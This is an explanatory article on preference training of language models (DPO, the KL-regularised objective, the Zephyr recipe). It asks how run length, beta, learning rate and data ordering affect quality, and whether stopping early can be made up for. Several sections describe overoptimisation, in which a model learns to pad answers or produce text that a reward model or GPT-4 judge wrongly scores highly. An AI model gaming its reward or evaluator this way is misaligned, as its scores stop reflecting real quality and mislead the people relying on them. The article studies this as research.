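# Undertrained alignment: how the length of preference training affects a language model, and whether cheap later adjustments can make up for stopping early

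## What is preference training, and what does it mean to stop it too early?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. This last stage makes the better kind of answer more probable. It is short compared with the earlier stages, but it still takes computing time. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full run of one open recipe on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 12 GPU-hours, and a run with a fifth of the steps takes about 2.5. Larger models take more. Developers therefore have a reason to stop early and make up for any loss with a method that needs less computing time. Whether that can work depends on what the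 training aims at and on what counts as early.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

A pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both occur in the text it learned from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model.

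Preference training works badly when SFT is skipped. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model that a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built on the pretrained Mistral 7B. The team scored several variants on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. SFT alone scored 6.64, SFT followed by one pass of preference training scored 7.00, and preference training without SFT scored 4.76. The last variant had not learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

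SFT gives the model only answers to imitate, while a preference pair also gives it one to move away from. Pairs are also cheaper to collect because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. GPT-4, rather than people, made the comparisons for Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four model-written answers each, which GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They took the answer with the highest mean score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The rejected answers seem to matter, because the MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19 when the team ran a second round of SFT on the top-scored answers alone.

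### The objective and its optimum

To turn pairs into something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

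If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it began. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, normally the SFT model, the objective is

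$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers produced by the model in training. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The divergence is zero at the start of training. Beta sets the size of the penalty per nat. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In the reinforcement-learning version, the training algorithm samples answers from the current model, scores them, subtracts beta times the log-ratio from each score, updates the weights and repeats.

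This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the SFT model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This follows because both terms of the objective are averages over the same answers, so they combine into a single KL divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side above, plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals the right-hand side. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the derivation line by line.

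In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The SFT model gives the good answer a 10% probability and the bad one 90%. With beta at 1, the good answer's weight grows by a factor of 2.7, which raises its probability at the optimum to 23%, and the KL divergence from the SFT model is 0.07 nats. With beta at 0.25, the weight grows by a factor of 55, the probability rises to 86%, and the divergence is 1.6 nats. With beta at 0.1, the probability is 99.96%. These values all describe the optimum, and a training run of finite length may stop well before reaching it.

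### DPO, worked for one pair

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and solved it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference. It cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the probabilities that two language models assign to two answers:

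$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here is one preference pair with invented numbers and beta set to 0.1. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so values in the negative hundreds are normal.

| | Log-prob., preferred | Log-prob., rejected | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | Beta × difference | Loss |
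|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (the SFT model) | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After one possible update | −118 | −115 | +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| After another | −123 | −120 | −3 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

Before the update the model is identical to the reference, so the bracket is zero, the implied chance of the preferred answer winning is 50% and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The SFT model gives the rejected answer a higher probability, but this does not affect the loss because DPO counts only changes from the reference. In the second row the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2 nats and the rejected answer's has fallen by 5. Multiplying the difference of 7 by beta gives 0.7, which raises the implied chance to 67% and lowers the loss to 0.403. The third row has the same loss even though both answers have become less probable, because the loss depends only on the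 difference between the two changes.

Beta determines how much a given gap lowers the loss. At a beta of 0.01, the same 7-nat gap would lower the loss only to 0.659, and reaching 0.403 would take a gap of 70 nats. The strength of each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to beta times the probability that the model's implied rewards assign to the wrong order. In the example, where beta is 0.1, that product falls from 0.050 to 0.033, and it keeps shrinking as the gap widens.

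The DPO loss never reaches zero. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 70 nats brings it to about 0.001, and a wider gap would lower it further. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO, present only through the reference model. Beta determines the solution that each training step moves toward, so Lambert treats the KL distance as fixed by beta. But the distance at a given moment also depends on how long the model has trained. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with seven values of beta. The KL divergence at the end of an epoch (one pass through the dataset) clearly depended on beta, but it also kept growing within the epoch. Training for few steps and using a large beta are therefore two separate ways to keep a model close to its SFT starting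 point.

### Steps, pairs and distance

"A short run" can refer to the number of weight updates, the number of distinct preference pairs the model has seen, or how far the model has moved from its starting point. The later Zephyr recipe, which many experiments on shortened training take as their full run, uses about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128, which makes 478 steps in one epoch. Each pair appears once, so a run with 20% of the steps also sees only about 12,000 pairs. When Zheng and colleagues shortened the recipe to 10%, 20% and 40%, they described the change as one of training steps or, equivalently, of data. We cannot tell from their short runs whether a deficit comes from too few updates or too few examples. Separating the two would require an experiment that repeats a small set of pairs for the full 478 steps.

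Distance follows yet another pattern. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* logs results on held-out pairs from one run of this recipe. The card doesn't state beta, but its reward and log-probability columns imply a value of 0.01, which can be used to calculate the SFT model's log-probabilities.

| Steps | Pairs seen | Log-prob., preferred | Log-prob., rejected | Gap opened (nats) | Held-out loss |
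|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −263 | −263 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 12,800 | −304 | −351 | 47 | 0.585 |
| 200 | 25,600 | −355 | −438 | 84 | 0.525 |
| 300 | 38,400 | −350 | −439 | 89 | 0.513 |
| 400 | 51,200 | −373 | −474 | 102 | 0.505 |
| 478 | about 61,000 | −368 | −468 | 100 | 0.504 |

As in the third row of the invented example, both answers lost probability in this real run, and the rejected one lost about twice as much. It is not well understood where the lost probability goes, though Lambert mentions a suggestion that it goes to kinds of answer that appear nowhere in the dataset. More than four-fifths of the final gap was there after 200 steps, well under half the run. This is partly because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, climbs for the first tenth of the run in this recipe and then declines along a cosine curve. This matters when comparing short runs, because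 a checkpoint from step 100 of a 478-step run is a different model from the one produced by a run planned for 100 steps. At step 100, updates are still large in the longer run but have become small in the shorter one.

Tunstall and colleagues trained the original Zephyr on 61,000 pairs for three epochs, in batches of 32 and with beta at 0.1, which comes to about 5,700 steps. Held-out rewards in a copy of its model card at FriendliAI imply that log-probability fell by 45 nats for preferred answers and 83 for rejected ones. In the 478-step run, the falls were 105 and 205 nats. The original Zephyr moved less than half as far with twelve times as many updates, most likely because its beta was ten times larger. The comparison is rough, since the SFT models and dataset versions differed.

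Log-probabilities on dataset answers are also only a proxy for the KL divergence, which averages over the model's own answers. Another measure is the change in the weights, which Zheng and colleagues computed for the one-epoch model as a Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. Preference training had moved the weights by 0.036 and SFT by 0.988, nearly 28 times as much. A change that small in the weights accompanied a change by a factor of $e^{100}$ or more in the probability of a whole answer. The small weight change also prompted the idea of weight extrapolation, which continues the straight line from the SFT weights through the preference-trained weights instead of training further.

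### How to tell whether a model got better

Loss and ranking accuracy, which are measured during training, are poor guides to quality. In their 2024 experiments on summarising Reddit posts with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between either measure and how often a judge preferred a model's summaries. The falling losses in the table above therefore show little more than that the optimiser was working.

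Researchers can estimate a model's quality with little effort by generating answers to a fixed set of prompts, scoring them with a separate reward model and taking the mean. On the one-epoch Zephyr recipe, Zheng and colleagues report a mean of 3.42 for the SFT model and 6.16 after the full run. These scores are meaningful only in comparison with others from the same reward model, because the scale has no fixed zero. They also reflect that model's mistakes. Further training can raise the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation, and a reward score alone cannot reveal it. The risk is greatest when the same reward model was also used to choose the settings, as it was for weight extrapolation in that paper.

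Win rates use a judge that compares two answers side by side instead of a reward model. The most common version, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions, which the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to each instruction. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and it depends heavily on the baseline. The original Zephyr scored 90.6% on the first AlpacaEval, where the baseline was the much weaker text-davinci-003. A model trained with the one-epoch recipe scores 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, although Hugging Face considers the two models comparable.

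Judges of this kind also favor long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Changing only this instruction raised the win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. This is a serious confound for preference training, because answers get longer as training continues. In the shortened runs of Zheng and colleagues, average answer length grew by more than half between 10% and 40% of the steps.

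The length-controlled win rate is the usual remedy. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This narrows the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

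Correcting for length changes how large the benefit of training looks. From the SFT model to the end of the Zephyr run, the raw win rate triples, from 4.7% to 14.7%, while the length-controlled rate doubles, from 8.7% to 17.3%. The correction covers only length, but judges also favour lists. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 also favours wordy answers that may be wrong and models trained on its own output. The last bias is a particular concern for Zephyr, whose preference labels came from GPT-4. None of these scores is a good measure of arithmetic or safety, and the Zephyr team expressly left safety out of their work.

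### Three senses of "undertrained"

In its loosest sense, "undertrained" means trained for fewer steps than the recipe specifies. By this standard the 20% run of Zheng and colleagues is undertrained, and its length-controlled win rate is lower, at 12.9% against 17.3% for the full run. But the length of a recipe is a choice, and it can change. Hugging Face's *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* explains that, after a few thousand wrong labels were found in UltraFeedback, along with a bug that had cut SFT short, one epoch with beta at 0.01 was enough to match the original three epochs at 0.1. Nobody calls the new recipe undertrained, although it makes only a third as many passes over the data as the old one.

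In a stricter sense, a model is undertrained if continuing the same run would have made it better. Quality can rise and then fall during a run, so the best stopping point can come before or after the one the recipe sets. Rafailov and colleagues found that most of their loosely constrained runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch, so a model stopped there would skip three-quarters of the schedule without losing quality. The original Zephyr improved with longer training, scoring 7.00 on MT-Bench after one epoch and 7.34 after three, even though it had strongly overfitted the training pairs after the first. Finding the peak requires training past it, and its position may depend on the measure of quality used.

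In the most demanding sense, a run is undertrained if its quality is below the best that any number of steps, any beta and any learning rate could have produced from the same pairs, starting model and method. A run can reach its own peak and still fall below this ceiling, for example if beta was badly chosen. Nobody observes the ceiling directly, but a better model made from the same pairs proves that the first was below it. The 478-step Zephyr model looks like such a case, since weight extrapolation raised its length-controlled win rate from 17.3% to 20.2% with no further data. If the full run was below the ceiling, a shortened run that outperforms it after some adjustment may still be well short of what better-tuned training would have achieved with those 61,000 pairs.

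## How does quality change as training goes on, and why can it fall?

With the Zephyr recipe, answers got better with each longer training run that Zheng and colleagues tested, and about half of the improvement came in the first fifth of the steps. They trained three separate models from the same SFT model, for 10%, 20% and 40% of the 478 steps, and used Hugging Face's released model as the full run. The table gives each model's score on the 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions and its share of the full run's gain over the SFT model.

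| Steps | Reward score | Share of gain | Length-controlled win rate | Share of gain | Raw win rate | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 3.42 | 0% | 8.7% | 0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 48 (10%) | 3.97 | 20% | 10.4% | 20% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 96 (20%) | 4.70 | 47% | 12.9% | 49% | 8.6% | 39% |
| 191 (40%) | 5.77 | 86% | 14.6% | 69% | 12.1% | 74% |
| 478 (100%) | 6.16 | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 14.7% | 100% |

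The second tenth of the run added more than the first on all three measures, so returns do not diminish before the 20% mark. How much is left to gain after 40% depends on the measure. The last 287 steps bring only 14% of the improvement in reward score, but 31% of the improvement in length-controlled win rate. A developer who looked only at the reward score would probably stop at 40%.

The gain of 2.7 points between 40% and 100% of training is probably real, since all three measures rose, but its size is uncertain. With 805 instructions and a true win rate near 15%, the raw win rate has a standard error of up to 1.3 points from chance alone, and the length-controlled rate probably has a similar one. The gain is therefore about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. Both models answered the same instructions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Zheng and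 colleagues report only one run at each length.

Short runs do worse partly because their updates are small. Zheng and colleagues repeated the 20% run with higher learning rates and scored the results on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The recipe's rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ gave a reward of 4.37, twice that rate gave 5.20, and four times gave 5.33. The 40% run at the ordinary rate scored 5.30 on the same prompts, so quadrupling the learning rate did about as much as doubling the number of steps, and it took no extra computing time. A second pass over the same pairs also helped, though a third undid most of that gain. These scores come from a single reward model, with no win rates to check them against, but they suggest that anyone comparing a short run with a long one should first tune the short run's learning rate.

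### A peak in the first quarter of an epoch

Rafailov and colleagues got a different result in 2024 when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used models from Pythia, an older open family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained them for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset. Most runs with a small beta had their best win rate a quarter of the way through the epoch, then got worse.

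In batches of 128, a quarter of that epoch is about 180 steps. The learning rate took 150 steps to reach its full value, so these runs peaked soon afterwards. The 40% Zephyr run was almost exactly as long, so the two studies agree for about the first 180 steps when training is measured in steps. After that, the Zephyr model kept improving slowly, while the Pythia models declined. The position of the peak is approximate because Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only four checkpoints before the end of each run.

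They also compared three losses. Each is a function of $x$, which is beta times the gap that training has opened between the preferred and the rejected answer:

- DPO uses $-\log\sigma(x)$, which always rewards a wider gap.
- SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-x)$, which stops pushing once $x$ reaches 1.
- IPO uses $(x-1)^2$, which pushes back when $x$ goes above 1.

With beta at 0.1, $x$ reaches 1 at a gap of 10 nats. Models trained with SLiC declined much as those trained with DPO did. Models trained with IPO ended with a lower KL divergence at the same beta, and the one with 6.9 billion parameters hardly declined at all. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. Quality also rose and then fell when Gemma 2, a newer model with 2 billion parameters, was trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and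 harmlessness, so the effect isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries.

### The overoptimisation curve

Runs with different betas are easier to compare when quality is plotted against distance instead of steps. Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning on a reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

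In the original work, $R$ was a trusted reward score, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depended on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues replaced that score with GPT-4 win rates. Since $R$ is zero at $d=0$, it is best read as the gain over the SFT model.

The slope of the curve is $a - b\log d - b$. It is positive near the start and reaches zero where

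$$\log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

Beyond that point the slope is negative, so $d^*$ is the peak, where the gain is $b\,d^*$. For example, suppose the gain is measured in points of win rate, with invented constants $a = 20$ and $b = 10$. Then $\log d^* = 1$, so the peak is at $d^* = 2.72$, or a KL divergence of 7.4 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 26.1 |
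| 7.4 | 2.72 | 27.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 24.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 19.5 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The first nat adds 20 of the 27.2 points, and the next 6.4 nats add the other 7.2. Continuing to 54.6 nats erases the whole gain.

The constants set the height and position of the hump but not its shape. If $u$ is the distance as a fraction of $d^*$, the model keeps a share $u(1-\log u)$ of the peak gain. A model that stops at a quarter of the best KL divergence has $u = 0.5$ and keeps 85% of the gain, while one that reaches four times the best divergence has $u = 2$ and keeps 61%. If the curve is right, stopping early loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor, at least when the error is in how far the model moves.

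The fitted formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. A quadratic in $d$ that starts at zero and has the same peak keeps 75% of the gain at a quarter of the best divergence and none of it at four times the best divergence. Overshooting is worse than undershooting under both formulas, but how much worse depends on the formula and can't be determined from the data.

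Training moves a model rightwards along this curve, since the KL divergence rose almost continuously in all these runs. A large beta slows this movement, so a run may end before it reaches the peak. Quality then rises throughout training, as it appears to have done for Zephyr.

### Why the two studies disagree

The learning rate and batch size can't explain the difference, because both teams used the same values. Beta is also an unlikely explanation. The Zephyr recipe appears to use 0.01, a loose constraint, and judging by the Pythia runs, that should have made the decline start earlier.

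The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, is a better candidate. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, while Zheng and colleagues used AdamW. When Zheng and colleagues tried RMSProp on their 20% run, the reward score rose from 4.37 to 4.88 with no extra steps, and average answer length rose from 294 to 344 tokens. If RMSProp moves a model further per step, the Pythia runs would have peaked sooner.

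The models differ as well. The original Zephyr started from Mistral 7B, a stronger model than any Pythia, and among the Pythia models the weakest declined first. The judge may also matter. A Zephyr model that learned quirks in GPT-4's preferences from its labels could score higher when a GPT-4 model judged its answers. People labelled the Reddit summaries, and quirks learned from their labels may not have raised scores from a GPT-4 judge as much.

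The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Zheng and colleagues have no measurements between steps 191 and 478, so their model could have been better at step 300 than at the end. Nobody has changed the optimiser, the model, the task and the judge one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes to the disagreement.

### What a stopping rule has to measure

Loss and ranking accuracy are easy to record, but in the Pythia runs they had almost no relation to the win rate with either DPO or SLiC, so neither is much use for deciding when to stop. With IPO, ranking accuracy had a weak positive correlation with win rate, but this came entirely from mixing models of different sizes, since larger models both rank pairs better and write better summaries. Among models of one size, the correlation vanished. In pretraining and SFT, by contrast, models with lower loss are usually better.

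Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of why the loss can mislead. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset holds two contradictory labels, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other preferring 2 to 1. Answer 3 never appears. If the SFT model gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. A model that gives each of them half the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives answer 3 almost every time and splits the remaining probability equally between 1 and 2, even if answer 3 is nonsense. Real preference data leave nearly every possible answer to a prompt unlabelled, so there is a lot of room for this to happen.

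A stopping rule therefore has to be based on answers that the model writes. A straightforward method is to save checkpoints at regular intervals, generate answers from each to a fixed set of held-out prompts, and have a judge compare them with a fixed baseline, with a correction for length. Training stops once the score has clearly fallen. With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.1 points, so a two-point dip between checkpoints is only weak evidence of a real decline. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 prompts.

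The best checkpoint's score is partly due to luck, so its final score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose it. After finding that quality peaks near step 180, a developer might get a better model than the saved checkpoint by starting a new run with a learning-rate schedule that ends there, although neither study tested this.

### Longer answers

The easiest thing for a model to learn from many preference datasets is to write longer answers. In the UltraFeedback training pairs, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277.

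To see what this bias does, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training pairs by how much longer the preferred answer was than the rejected one, starting with the largest difference.

| Share of the steps | Random order: reward | Random order: tokens | Longest margins first: reward | Longest margins first: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.59 | 262 | 4.62 | 770 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 294 | 5.05 | 748 |
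| 40% | 5.30 | 407 | 4.90 | 671 |

After 48 steps, the model trained on sorted data was writing answers nearly three times as long as those of the model trained on randomly ordered pairs, and its reward was a full point higher. By 40% of the way through training, its reward had started to fall and the other model had overtaken it. A comparison at the 20% mark would have favored the dataset that later did worse. The reward model seems to have scored longer answers higher, at least up to a point, so an early rise in reward can come partly from padding.

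Two findings seem to conflict on when this bias does the most harm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more training steps make a model more prone to learn it. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward (beta times the change in an answer's log-probability) could be predicted from answer length alone. Length explained more of the variation in weak models and in models that had not moved far from their starting point. The two findings are compatible if length is one of the first things a model learns. Length would then account for most of a small early change and a smaller part of a larger later one, even as the answers kept getting longer.

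Correcting for length during training does not remove the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its summaries did better on a length-corrected comparison, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, which suggests that length is not the only shortcut the model can learn. The penalty may even have made the fall worse.

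### Where the lost probability goes

During DPO the preferred answers usually become less probable, as they did by 105 nats in the 478-step Zephyr run. This looks alarming, but it is partly just another measure of distance. Developers often run SFT on the preferred answers first, which makes those answers typical of the reference model. For such answers, Rafailov and colleagues point out,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

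A KL divergence can't be negative, so the average on the left has to fall as soon as the model's output probabilities change. In their runs, the win rate rose as this average began to fall, and dropped only after the average had fallen a long way. Quality depends on which answers gain the probability that the preferred ones lose.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace much of it to the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the next token (its logits) into probabilities. When training pushes down a token $k$ with step size $\eta$, the logits change as follows:

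$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1-p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

Every other token gets a boost in proportion to its existing probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ at one position in a rejected answer, first for a rejected token that was already improbable and then for one that was fairly likely. The starting numbers are invented.

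| Next token | Rejected token unlikely: before | After | Rejected token likely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 66% | 76% | 48% | 65% |
| Second | 22% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Third | 11% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 28% | 11% |

On the right, the rejected token loses 17 points and nearly all of them go to the most likely token, as one would hope. On the left, the rejected token starts with less than one point, yet the most likely token gains ten. Those points come from the second and third tokens, which may have been good choices. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, but once the two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the upward push does not cancel the squeeze at this position. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, these changes carry over to similar answers elsewhere.

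Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs for eight epochs, and the log-probability of every kind of text they tracked fell, including both answers in each pair, paraphrases of those answers, and unrelated sentences. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. Summed over the answer, this rose from −113 to −63, a gain of 50 nats, whereas SFT on the preferred answers had raised the log-probability of those answers by only 40 nats. A model that puts this much probability on its most likely tokens easily gets stuck repeating phrases.

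*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a smaller measurement that fits the same account. On Pythia 410M, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 nats and of rejected answers by 26.4, while raising that of the most likely output by 5.9. The gap between preferred and rejected answers widened by about 14 nats, which alone would have suggested that training was working.

The squeeze gets stronger as rejected answers become less probable, so the damage tends to come late. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why the probability of preferred answers can hold up at first and then decay. DPO's push on a pair weakens as the gap widens, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that it often doesn't weaken enough to prevent the damage when the rejected answer is an "easy negative",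 one to which the model already assigns very low probability. The Zephyr run supports this. With beta at 0.01 and a final gap of 100 nats, the push on an average pair still has 54% of its initial strength, although the rejected answers are by then $e^{205}$ times less probable than at the start. Yet that model's win rate was higher at the end of the run than 40% of the way through, so the conditions for squeezing can evidently be present for a long time before they outweigh the benefits of training.

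### Pairs that are too alike

Training can also shift probability to unintended answers when the two answers in a pair are similar. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In the worst stretch of training, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In another test, they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained.

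They explain this geometrically. A language model represents each token as a vector, and training on such a pair raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. For example, on a scale of agreement with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, the direction from "Never" to "No" is upwards and "Yes" is further up than "No", so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The subtraction cancels whatever the two answers have in common, and the remainder may have little to do with why one was preferred.

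For whole answers, a score derived from the model's internal representations measures how similar the two answers in a pair are. In a test on UltraFeedback, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking by this score. The more similar the paired answers were, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the outcome.

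Razin and colleagues note that this displacement often seems harmless on general chat data, since models trained with DPO improve. It does no harm when the probability moves to paraphrases of the preferred answer.

### Answers the model no longer gives

The pairs in a fixed dataset stay the same while the model changes, so late in a run like Zephyr's, training compares two texts the model would almost never write and gives it no information about the answers it now writes. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this is how overoptimisation arises in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They prove that, under mild conditions, infinitely many solutions minimise the loss while assigning probability to answers outside the data.

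They also built a toy version in which a small network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They trained it first to imitate three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. Both sequences in the pair could lose much of their probability, which moved to a few sequences the network had never seen. This happened with all three losses and with betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO results varied considerably between repeats, and training on one pair is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is in a dataset of 61,000 pairs.

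### Fresh pairs from the model itself

If old pairs are the problem, one obvious fix is to collect new ones. Pairs are on-policy when the model in training wrote both answers, and off-policy when they come from other models or from people. On-policy pairs should work better according to the softmax arithmetic above, because an answer the model has just written is not very improbable, so pushing it down takes less probability from the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why earlier studies often found on-policy training better, but they did not compare the two directly themselves.

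The released models that Zheng and colleagues evaluated are consistent with this. Two trained by iterative DPO, in which developers repeatedly sample new answers, label them and train on them, had length-controlled win rates of 24.0% and 36.0%. Five trained by DPO on fixed pairs had win rates between 10.0% and 21.2%. This is weak evidence because the models also differ in their starting points, data and label sources.

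Razin and colleagues found that on-policy sampling can produce preference data that makes a model worse at the behavior being trained. To make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, they sampled two answers per request from the model, preferred refusals to compliance, and ran DPO. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. On-policy sampling had avoided improbable answers but produced very similar ones. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and training shifted probability away from refusals in general. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

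These pairs were fresh only at the start, since the team did not resample during training. Iterative DPO does resample, but if each round makes the model more likely to produce phrases it already uses often, the next round's pairs will contain more of them. Ren and Sutherland expect this bias to build up over the rounds. Using a reward model to label the new pairs also brings back the original form of overoptimisation, in which the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

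Ren and Sutherland tested a less compute-intensive way to keep rejected answers from being improbable. Before DPO, they ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. Two judges then compared the resulting model with one given ordinary SFT and the same amount of DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
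| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

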